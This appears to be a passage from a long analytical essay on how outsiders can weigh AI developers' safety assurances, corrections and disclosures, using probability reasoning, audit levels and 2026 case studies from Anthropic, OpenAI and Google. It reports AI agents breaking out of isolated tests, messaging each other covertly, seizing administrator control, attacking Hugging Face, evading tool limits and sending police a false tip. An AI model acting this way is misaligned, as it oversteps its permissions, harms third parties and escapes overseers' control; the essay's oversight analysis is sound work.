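Developers could make their records easier to check. Miller recommends that managers commit to explaining afterwards why results differed from their forecasts, and Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about a public commitment six months after they make it. An AI developer could do both by listing in each new system card the main assurances from the previous one, with the outcome of each and the evidence for it. Outsiders would still have to check the list for omissions, but they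 would not have to compile it themselves.

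## Interpret corrections and retractions

A developer that corrects or retracts an assurance knew less than it appeared to, which is a reason to give its next assurance less weight. But it was also willing to admit this, which may be a reason to trust it more.

The two effects can differ a lot in size. In the ledger where eight of a developer's ten assurances held, the estimated accuracy was 75%. If the developer admits that one of those eight was wrong, the record becomes seven in ten and the estimate falls to 67%. The drop is the same however the error came to light.

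A correction is stronger evidence of honesty when nobody else knew about the error. Suppose an honest developer discloses 80% of such errors and a strategic one discloses 20%. A disclosure then raises the probability that the developer is honest from 50% to 80%, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a newspaper already has the story, perhaps 98% of honest developers and 90% of strategic ones would confirm it, so confirmation raises the probability from 50% to only 52%.

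### Questions that decide the balance

Who found the error matters most, because a developer that finds its own mistake could usually have kept quiet, whereas one responding to a journalist or a victim has little choice.

When a developer corrects a claim, the observer should also ask how long it took to notice the problem, which reflects how well it monitors its models, and how long it then waited to tell anyone, which reflects its willingness to disclose.

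A good correction appears on the original page, so that people who relied on the old statement will see it. The developer should also explain which part of its method failed and what it has changed, since otherwise the same mistake may affect its other assurances.

Finally, the observer should ask whether the correction hurt the developer. Lowering a risk estimate just before a release sacrifices nothing, but raising it may lose the company sales, so the company has less reason to announce a higher figure unless it believes that figure.

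### Anthropic's disclosures from July to October 2026

Anthropic's reports on its models' unauthorised actions show why these questions can have mixed answers. The company began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three break-ins the company had found in 141,006 test runs.

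In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that it had missed in its first review. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. Software first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

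A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

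| Date of report | What Anthropic had examined | What it reported | What the report left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 hacking-test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three break-ins, the earliest in April | Runs it had wrongly left out, and other kinds of test |
| 9 September | The missed batch, then about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking | A fourth break-in, from January | Less severe conduct, and anything the search failed to flag |
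| 9 October | Other tests and use by its own staff | Four further kinds of conduct, with "minimal real-world impact" | Cases it had not yet identified |

None of these reports covers every unauthorised action by a Claude model. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic's count of four excludes this case. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

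### Which earlier statements were wrong

Anthropic said in July that it had identified three break-ins, and the fourth does not make that statement false. But it also said that the earliest incidents dated to April, which was wrong because the fourth happened in January. Anthropic later said it was no longer confident that the models had sincerely believed they were in a simulation.

The September claim that there were no other cases of similar severity is harder to judge. Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. That is easy to accept for the murder tip, which a spam filter caught, but less obvious for another case from the October report, described in Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026). In that case, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run a calculation there. The September claim probably held if severity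 means damage done, but this case looks more like the earlier ones if severity means using a system without permission.

The observer could ask Anthropic whether the October cases were among the 481 million transcripts. If they were, the company either missed them or saw them and judged them too minor to mention. If they weren't, the September search was narrower than its size suggests.

News reports of a correction can introduce new errors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* said the four break-ins in Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October were previously undisclosed, although Anthropic had published all four by 9 September. An observer who trusted the article might count them twice. The article also attributes the open internet connection to an error by the testing partner, but in July Anthropic called it a misunderstanding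 between the two companies. The observer should read the filing before concluding that Anthropic has shifted the blame.

### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Anthropic found most of these cases itself, although the UK institute reported its own. The operator of a link-shortening service also noticed that Claude was using it and wrote to Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have kept them secret, and its disclosure is good evidence of candour. But other companies' actions prompted much of the searching. OpenAI's disclosure led to the July review, and Anthropic found the fourth break-in because it was preparing material for METR.

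The delays came mostly from slow detection.

| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, according to police | 9 October |

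Philadelphia police called the delay in telling them about the fake tip "unacceptable", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Going by the notification date police give, Anthropic took 72 days to discover what had happened and another 9 to tell them, so they have a strong complaint about monitoring but a weaker one about secrecy.

Anthropic did less well at marking its old statements as outdated. In the July post, it promised to update the page if any details changed. On 9 September, the day it published the new assessment, the only correction marked on that page was a change to the name of an evaluation, dated 3 August. A reader who found the July post through a search engine would still have read that there were three incidents, the earliest in April. The observer should check whether Anthropic has since added a notice.

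People who received the old information directly also need the correction. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar still refers to three incidents, repeats the April date, and complains that the company had not provided information members of Congress requested. If Anthropic corrected the date publicly but not in its replies to Congress, the correction was incomplete.

Anthropic repaired its methods, but its first repairs dealt with only part of the problem. In July it blamed a faulty set-up that had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Freedom Bunker points out that most of the October cases came from tests that use the live internet by design, so checking for accidental connections would not have prevented them. In October Anthropic said that most of these cases involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Los Angeles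 Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). It said it was changing its training, and it turned off internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

Publishing the October report was probably against Anthropic's interest, because it appeared six weeks before the company first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the proceeds at more than $81 billion. However, hiding the cases would have been risky, because investors can sue over missing information and Philadelphia police had already announced the false tip. The October report is therefore weaker evidence of candour than the July one.

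In the July report, Anthropic also compared itself favourably with OpenAI, partly because it saw its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later had to revise that interpretation, but its admission of three break-ins stood. An observer can fairly readily accept the damaging facts in a disclosure and still wait for better evidence before accepting the flattering explanation.

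An outside investigation by METR may settle some of this. In September Anthropic said it had signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the report does not confirm the count of four.

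### Two corrections made under pressure

In June 2026, after a public outcry, Anthropic reversed undisclosed limits on Claude Fable 5. Unlike a company that discovers a forgotten incident, Anthropic had chosen to impose these limits, so somebody there knew about them from the start. The reversal shows that Anthropic responds to public anger, but it is weak evidence that the company would have disclosed the limits without the outcry.

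The episode also affects how much weight a later denial deserves. In November, developers alleged that Claude was secretly sabotaging their work on AI models, and Anthropic denied it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper published records that he said showed Claude agents removing members' skin-tone preferences against instructions. About 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

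If the records are accurate, they are good evidence that Claude disobeyed Keeper's staff, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic told it to. The same rule discarded preferences about features the software didn't track, such as freckles, which suggests clumsy programming as well as any objection to skin tone. Keeper's chief executive had asked a rival's model to look for sabotage, and a leading question can produce the answer it suggests. Still, Anthropic had concealed limits on a model once before, so an observer should want more than its word that it had not done so again.

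Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to AI companies, lists a May incident in which Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during an outside firm's hacking exercise. The public learned of it on 18 September, at least 110 days later, when The Wall Street Journal contacted Google. Google confirmed the incident, but that is weak evidence of its honesty, because denying a story the newspaper could prove would have been reckless.

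To judge the delay, an observer needs to know when Google found out. Google stayed silent for almost four months if it knew in May, but its monitoring was poor if it learned only in September. Anthropic urged other developers on 30 July to search their own tests, so an observer can also fairly ask whether Google did so in the next seven weeks.

### Whether revisions always go the same way

If a developer's first estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, later revisions should go in both directions. The chance that four independent revisions all make things look worse is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, and the chance that they all make things look better is the same. The chance that all four go in the same direction is therefore 1 in 8.

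A pattern that would arise one time in eight without bias doesn't prove bias, but it can still change an observer's mind. Suppose that 80% of the revisions made by a developer that habitually understates problems are for the worse. The probability of four such revisions in a row is then 0.8⁴, or 41%, compared with 6.25% for an unbiased developer. The likelihood ratio is about 6.6, which would raise an observer's probability that the developer habitually understates problems from 20% to about 62%.

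The test does not apply to a count of cases "identified to date". That number can only rise unless someone reclassifies a case, even if the developer is candid. The test also does not apply to the date of the earliest known incident, because new discoveries can only make it earlier. Anthropic's revisions of the count from three break-ins to four, and of the earliest date from April to January, are therefore not evidence that it understated the problem.

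The test is fairer when applied to the company's judgements. In July the company was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped after recognising a real target, but in September it thought this might have been luck. It also judged the causes to be more serious than it had in July. Its view of Claude Opus 4.7 arguably became milder. In July that was the only model it described as continuing after recognising a real system, but in September it reported that the model responded to signs that it lacked permission. Two revisions for the worse and one for the better are not evidence of bias, and they aren't independent, because all three came from the same investigation.

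### Estimating how many cases remain

Two separate searches of the same records can suggest how many cases both have missed. If the first search turns up *a* cases, the second turns up *b*, and *c* cases appear in both, then:

estimated total = *ab* / *c*

If the first search finds 20 cases and the second finds 15, with 10 in common, the second found half of the first search's cases. It probably found about half of all cases, which would put the total at about 30. Together the searches found 25 different cases, so about five are still missing.

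This works only if finding a case in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other, but real searches tend to find the same easy cases. If 20 of 60 incidents are so obvious that both searches always find them, and each search has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 40, then each search finds 24 cases on average, and they share 20.4. The formula then gives about 28, less than half the true total, because the large overlap makes the searches look thorough.

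For Anthropic, *a* is 3 from the July review, *b* is 4 from the search of 481 million transcripts and *c* is 3, so the estimate is 4, which would mean Anthropic has found every serious break-in. But the two searches did not cover the same records, because the July review never included the transcripts with the fourth case.

Readers can also judge the wide search by its success with the four cases Anthropic already knew about. If the search detects each case with probability *s*, it finds all four with probability *s*⁴. If there were a fifth case, it would find those four and miss the fifth with probability *s*⁴(1 − *s*). If every value of *s* from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely, these probabilities average 1/5 and 1/30, so the result is six times as likely if there are only four cases as if there are five.

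That supports Anthropic's count, but probably less strongly than the calculation suggests. The company knew about the four break-ins when it planned the wide search, and could have looked for similar ones. All four also came from tests by one partner. The wide search may have been good at finding break-ins like these and poor at finding others, in which case both methods would underestimate the total.

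### The danger of punishing every correction

An observer who only counts admitted incidents would rank Anthropic below a developer that reported none because it had never searched its records. Any count should therefore appear with the number of transcripts the developer examined and the kinds of conduct it looked for.

If every correction does as much damage as a scandal, developers will learn to stay silent. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business, and exposure by a journalist would cost $30 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence has an expected cost of $6 million, so a developer that cares only about money will say nothing. If customers reacted more mildly to voluntary admissions, so that one cost $5 million, it would disclose. It would also disclose at a cost of $10 million if the chance of exposure rose to 40%, because silence would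 then have an expected cost of $12 million.

Governments can also make it harder for developers to stay silent. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day of Anthropic's October report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties about security incidents. If the government enforces this, victims should learn more, but a notification will be weaker evidence of honesty because strategic developers will have to send one too.

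If observers forgave every correction, a developer could make careless assurances and fix them later without penalty. An observer can prevent this by counting the original assurance as one failure, however the error came to light, and lowering the estimate of the developer's honesty only if it hid the error or delayed admitting it. A developer that found a mistake nobody else knew about would then still have a reason to report it.

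## Look for evidence that separates sincere from strategic assurances

To decide whether a developer hid an error or made an honest mistake, an observer needs evidence of what the developer believed when it spoke. Evidence helps only if it is more probable under one explanation than the other. A developer will probably sound confident whether it believes its assurance or is bluffing, and it can produce a polished report in either case.

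The table gives invented probabilities that an observer would find each kind of evidence, and the resulting likelihood ratio in favour of a sincere assurance.

| Evidence | If the assurance is sincere | If it is strategic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sounds confident | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| It publishes a polished report | 80% | 70% | 1.1 |
| It tells investors, regulators and customers the same thing | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
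| Its private conduct matches the claim | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| It proves that a promised safeguard ran | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| It published its pass mark before the test | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| Outside evaluators chose the tests and could publish | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| An insider contradicts the claim at personal cost | 2% | 12% | 1/6 |
| Earlier internal documents contradict the claim | 5% | 40% | 1/8 |

On these figures, an observer who starts at 50% should become 86% confident that an assurance is sincere after learning that outside evaluators chose the tests and could publish the results. If the developer gives nobody that freedom, the observer's confidence should fall only to 42%.

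The observer shouldn't just multiply the ratios together. A careful strategic developer may make its filings, press statements and visible precautions agree, so a second match adds little to the first. Developers will also learn which evidence impresses people. Rosenstock suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for.

### Internal documents

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a developer believed if staff wrote them before the public statement, when they had no accusation to answer. Outsiders usually get them from leaks, official investigations or lawsuits.

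One employee's memo expressing worry about a company's claim is weak evidence that the company was insincere. If each of 200 employees independently has a 1% chance of writing such a memo, there is an 87% chance that at least one exists, even if the company has good reason to believe its claim. The observer needs to know whether the people who approved the statement had read the memo and accepted it. The available documents may also be unrepresentative, because a leaker may select the worst pages and a company that expects a lawsuit may tell its staff to write nothing damaging.

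The most useful document would reveal what the developer planned to say if its tests went badly. For example, an email ordering staff to call a model safe regardless of the test results would show that the assurance was strategic, even if the model then passed.

### The tobacco companies' denials

In January 1954, American cigarette companies published a newspaper advertisement, the Frank Statement, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to support research. A year earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had written in an internal survey that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His survey is a reason to doubt the advertisement, but it doesn't prove what the executives behind it believed.

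The evidence about later denials is much stronger. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, wrote privately that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies kept publicly disputing both points for decades.

The US government sued, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. According to her headings, reproduced in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*, documents from the 1960s and 1970s show that the companies recognised that smoking causes serious harm and feared that this knowledge could hurt them in court. "Despite their internal knowledge", they falsely denied the harm from 1964 onward. On addiction, she found that they feared regulation,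 lawsuits, social disapproval and lost profits, according to Tompkins County's *US Cigarette Companies Liable for Violating Federal Anti-Racketeering Statute*.

A tobacco company's wish to avoid lawsuits would not by itself prove that its denials were insincere, since a company that sincerely thought cigarettes were harmless would have had the same wish. Privately accepting that cigarettes were harmful while publicly denying it is much harder to explain innocently.

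In May 2009 an appeals court upheld the finding of liability against all the defendants except two disbanded industry bodies, and returned four issues to the trial court (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*). The companies asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that nobody had found that any individual said anything they believed to be false. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), Altria Group asked whether a company can intend fraud without evidence that any particular person in it did. The government replied that the appeals court had correctly rejected Altria's claim that it had not intended fraud (Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

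A spokesperson for an AI developer may sincerely repeat a claim that the company's researchers know is false, and the developer could then argue that the spokesperson didn't lie. But the assurance is still strategic if the company would have issued it whatever its researchers found, so whether the spokesperson lied is the wrong test.

Kessler's ruling came more than fifty years after the Frank Statement, and gathering evidence for the trial took four years. Someone judging an assurance about next month's model will usually have to rely on weaker evidence than internal documents.

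### Insiders, private conduct and different audiences

An employee who contradicts the company may lose a job, shares and friends, so few would do it unless they believed what they were saying. They can still be wrong, especially if they saw only part of the work. Former employees risk less. Yann LeCun, for example, had already left Meta when he said that the Llama 4 results were fudged. Former employees may also have a grievance or a competing business. Silence from staff is weak evidence that an assurance is sincere, because many have signed confidentiality agreements.

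*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewards for whistleblowers who reveal computing power that a developer has hidden. A reward would bring more people forward but also attract false tips. An informant's willingness to speak would then be weaker evidence, so investigators would have to rely on whether the tip checked out.

A developer's private conduct can help show whether it believes its own claim, provided it would act differently if it didn't. Suppose a developer says its new model is no better at hacking than the last one, but lets only ten employees use it and pays for round-the-clock monitoring. It may be worried about something it hasn't disclosed, or it may be protecting trade secrets. An observer could ask whether it treated the previous model the same way. Evidence of private conduct is most likely to come from former staff, auditors and contractors,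 since a developer can stage the precautions it describes in public.

Sometimes a developer's conduct fits both sincere and strategic assurances. OpenAI reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex's activity inside the company only after the fact, as one might expect if it believed the model could not act alone for long. A company that wanted to save money on monitoring would have done the same, so this conduct is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed.

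Statements to different audiences are easier to get. Kessler rejected the cigarette companies' strategy of claiming both that "everybody knew" their products were dangerous and that "nobody knows" what causes lung cancer. The first claim is useful against a smoker who sues, and the second against a regulator.

An observer comparing an AI developer's statements should check that they cover the same model and date and express the same degree of confidence. A filing for investors, for example, can sound far more alarming than a system card without contradicting it. Agreement between statements is only modest evidence of sincerity, because one legal department can approve every version of a false claim.

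### Pass marks fixed before the test

A developer that sets its pass mark in advance can't move it after seeing the score. It also has less freedom to run several tests and report only the most reassuring result.

Suppose a test gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. If the developer commits to one test, a reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. If it secretly runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, a dangerous model has an 83% chance of giving at least one reassuring result (1 − 0.7⁵). A safe model almost always gives one, so the ratio drops to 1.2.

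The developer could publish a dated test plan, or give it to an outsider who releases it with the results. The developer can still cheat by running the tests privately first or by choosing a pass mark that no current model could fail. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set the criteria instead of checking results against measures the company chose.

### What outside evaluators can detect

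Outside evaluators add little if the developer chooses the tests, limits the time and can block publication. Brundage and colleagues write that developers today can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They propose four levels of audit, each giving more confidence than the one below it.

| Level | Access and time | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
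|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; they query several versions of one system and see a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | At least months; they also see some model internals, logs and decision records, and interview staff | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
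| 3, high | Years; they have full access to models and can examine any part of the company | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; they also check hardware and make unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

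At the two lower levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. A Level 1 audit might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion is some evidence that the assurance is true, but it barely tests whether the developer is hiding something, because the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At Level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses.

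Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that Level 1 was already achievable, Level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and the higher levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They very roughly estimated that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. A large developer can hardly cite the price as a reason to refuse an audit, though it may reasonably worry about leaks and staff time. METR's initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic is far shorter than the multiyear engagement at Level 3.

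*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a narrower scale with three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question a model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built and tested it. At the middle level, they get limited access to its internal activity and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine all of its internals and retrain it. The paper suggests the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the results.

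The time evaluators get also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests, fix faulty ones and repeat surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

Full access to one model would not reveal a second model the developer had hidden, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see records of computing power and interview staff. The two proposals agree that outsiders need deeper access, but they aren't independent, because Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both. Several contributors to the Brundage proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more auditing.

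Before relying on an outside evaluation, an observer should find out who chose the tests, who paid and who could stop publication. A strategic developer may shop around for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and, from Level 3, payment by someone other than the audited company.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true. The label lets readers criticise the evidence without accusing anyone of lying.

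### Proof that a safeguard ran

Some claims about safeguards require less trust in the developer because users can check them mathematically. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a check for guardrails, programs that screen what an AI agent receives and produces.

The developer publishes the guardrail's code and runs it in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. The hardware calculates a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer then loads its own agent, which can stay secret, and the guardrail screens the agent's work. With each answer, the user can get a signed document containing the code's fingerprint and another of the request and answer. The user checks that the signature is genuine, calculates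 both fingerprints independently, and compares them with those in the document.

In simulated attacks, the check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the signed document and all 100 to the answer. The system slowed responses by 34% on average and needed a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

The proof establishes only that the guardrail ran, so the agent may still be unsafe. One guardrail in the experiments caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the developer could supply a valid proof for every message it missed. A malicious developer can also study the public code to work out how to get harmful answers past the guardrail. Users also have to trust the cloud provider, which was Amazon in this case.

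Large AI developers often keep their safeguards secret to make them harder to evade, so users could not calculate the fingerprint themselves. An auditor could inspect a secret safeguard and publish its fingerprint, but users would then have to trust the auditor. The proof would still be useful against a developer that advertises a safeguard and quietly switches it off to save money.

### Anthropic's denials about Claude's quality

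In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. On 9 September, Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating. It added that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". Eight days later, it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a technical account of three bugs.

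One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread work between servers, and in the worst hour after that the bug affected 16%. Another bug inserted stray characters or obvious programming errors into answers. The third, a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs into instructions for a chip), sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next word.

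| Part of the account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters | Users could search their saved conversations |
| Complaints jumped on 29 August | Anyone could look at the dates of public posts |
| The compiler had a fault | The engineers who developed the algorithm could run a short program that Anthropic sent them to reproduce it |
| The routing bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour | Users could not check this without Anthropic's logs |
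| Nobody lowered quality to cope with demand | Only internal records or staff could confirm this |

The checkable parts make it very likely that the bugs were real. They are weaker evidence that the denial was true, because a company that had secretly lowered quality would probably also have had some real bugs to blame. Suppose Anthropic had an 80% chance of finding and publishing bugs like these if the denial was true and a 30% chance if it was false. The account would then raise the probability that the denial was true from 50% to 73%. Anthropic also admitted that its own tests had missed the decline and that it had removed a workaround that was hiding the compiler fault, which are embarrassing details it had little reason to invent.

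In early 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* repeated that the company never intentionally degrades its models, and this time named one bug and two deliberate changes. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make responses faster. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, so it knowingly accepted some loss of quality. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Its first tests showed no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed both changes by 20 April.

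The denial is defensible if read literally, because Anthropic had changed product settings, not the underlying model. It had also told users about the March change and let them switch back. But a customer who read "never intentionally degrade" would not expect the company to have chosen a weaker default.

Anthropic's motive is harder to establish. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied a week before the update that the lower setting was tied to a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users suspected such a shortage, and that Anthropic said demand had stretched its infrastructure at peak hours. That makes the suspicion plausible, but a company with plenty of computing power might also have wanted faster responses. Messages between the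 staff who made the decision in March could show why they made it.

Outsiders could measure whether quality had fallen, but they could not determine why from those measurements. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that a director at the chip company AMD found her team's problems correlated with a February change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning. Anthropic did not list this change among the three causes it gave for the decline. The director may have found a real decline and blamed the wrong change, since several changes happened at about the same time.

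### When staff believe what suits the company

A company can reach a false conclusion without anyone lying, because people often come to believe what is convenient for them. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on a release may look harder for flaws in an alarming test than in a reassuring one. Colleagues who remain worried may leave, and those who stay will then be surrounded by people who agree with them.

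Most tests of sincerity fail to detect motivated belief of this kind because the staff believe the public statement. Internal documents match it, insiders repeat it in private, and the company takes only the precautions that seem necessary and tells investors the same thing it tells customers.

Suppose an assurance is equally likely to be true or false, and that staff always believe it if it is true but have a 60% chance of having talked themselves into believing it if it is false. Conclusive proof that they believed it should then raise an observer's estimate of the probability that it is true from 50% to only about 63%. If staff believed false assurances only 10% of the time, the same proof would raise the estimate to about 91%.

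A test of the claim itself doesn't have this weakness if the people running it don't share the staff's bias. Suppose outside evaluators then run a test that exposes a false assurance 80% of the time and never rejects a true one. If they find nothing wrong, the probability that the assurance is true rises from 63% to 89%, regardless of how the staff came to believe it.

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 could be biased even if they all answered honestly, because they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic could reduce this risk by asking staff to write down, before they see any results, what the model would have to do to change their minds. It could also ask the same question of researchers with no stake in the answer and give them enough access to test the model themselves.

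## Two assessments worked through

An observer can judge OpenAI's assurances about its tests of experimental models mostly in hindsight, because some of those tests went badly wrong in July 2026. A new model or measurement could still overturn Anthropic's assurance that AI has not doubled the pace of its development.

### What OpenAI said about its tests

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and secure places to test its models. The state's introduction gives no dates for these assurances and mostly paraphrases them, so the observer has to look for OpenAI's own words.

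| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said | What the statement covers | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | It reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex's activity inside the company only after the fact | Staff use of one coding model | An admission, not an assurance |
| 20 July | It had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" since it restored access to a model several weeks earlier | One long-running model in limited staff use | Unresolved |
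| 21 July | Its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment" | Its tests of hacking ability | Failed |
| 28 July | It had identified no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face | Its review up to that date | Doubtful |

The February admission is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight, although it concerned ordinary staff use, not hacking tests. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a reader's paraphrase of an older company document. According to the paraphrase, OpenAI reserved the right to keep using models it knew to be misaligned, inside "constrained environments". This describes a plan to rely on containment but doesn't show whether the containment worked.

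The statement of 20 July comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). An internal model had spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that confined it, then posted its work on a public website against instructions. OpenAI paused access to the model, improved its monitoring and restored limited access. The assurance that nothing serious had happened since then covers only this model, so it could be true even though OpenAI's security staff linked the company's models to the Hugging Face attack on the same day.

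A testable version of the broader assurance is: "In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's barriers and monitoring were good enough that its experimental models rarely got out of a test, and staff quickly stopped any that did." If the assurance meant that no model could get out, it was false, and no calculation is needed to show that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared service inside OpenAI. Agents found weaknesses in that service, used it to leave each other messages, and got online through it.

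| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and went online without permission | An internal team noticed both kinds of activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigated an outage and found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' access, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
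| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it | The next day, OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Agents took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the hacking test, and on 20 July they linked it to Hugging Face |

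Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, citing the state's complaint, reports that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks responding full-time.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but Hugging Face had caught the attack first and announced it five days before OpenAI did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also left out the warnings from May, June and early July, which it published on 26 August. It may not yet have connected those warnings with the attack, since it described its findings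 as preliminary.

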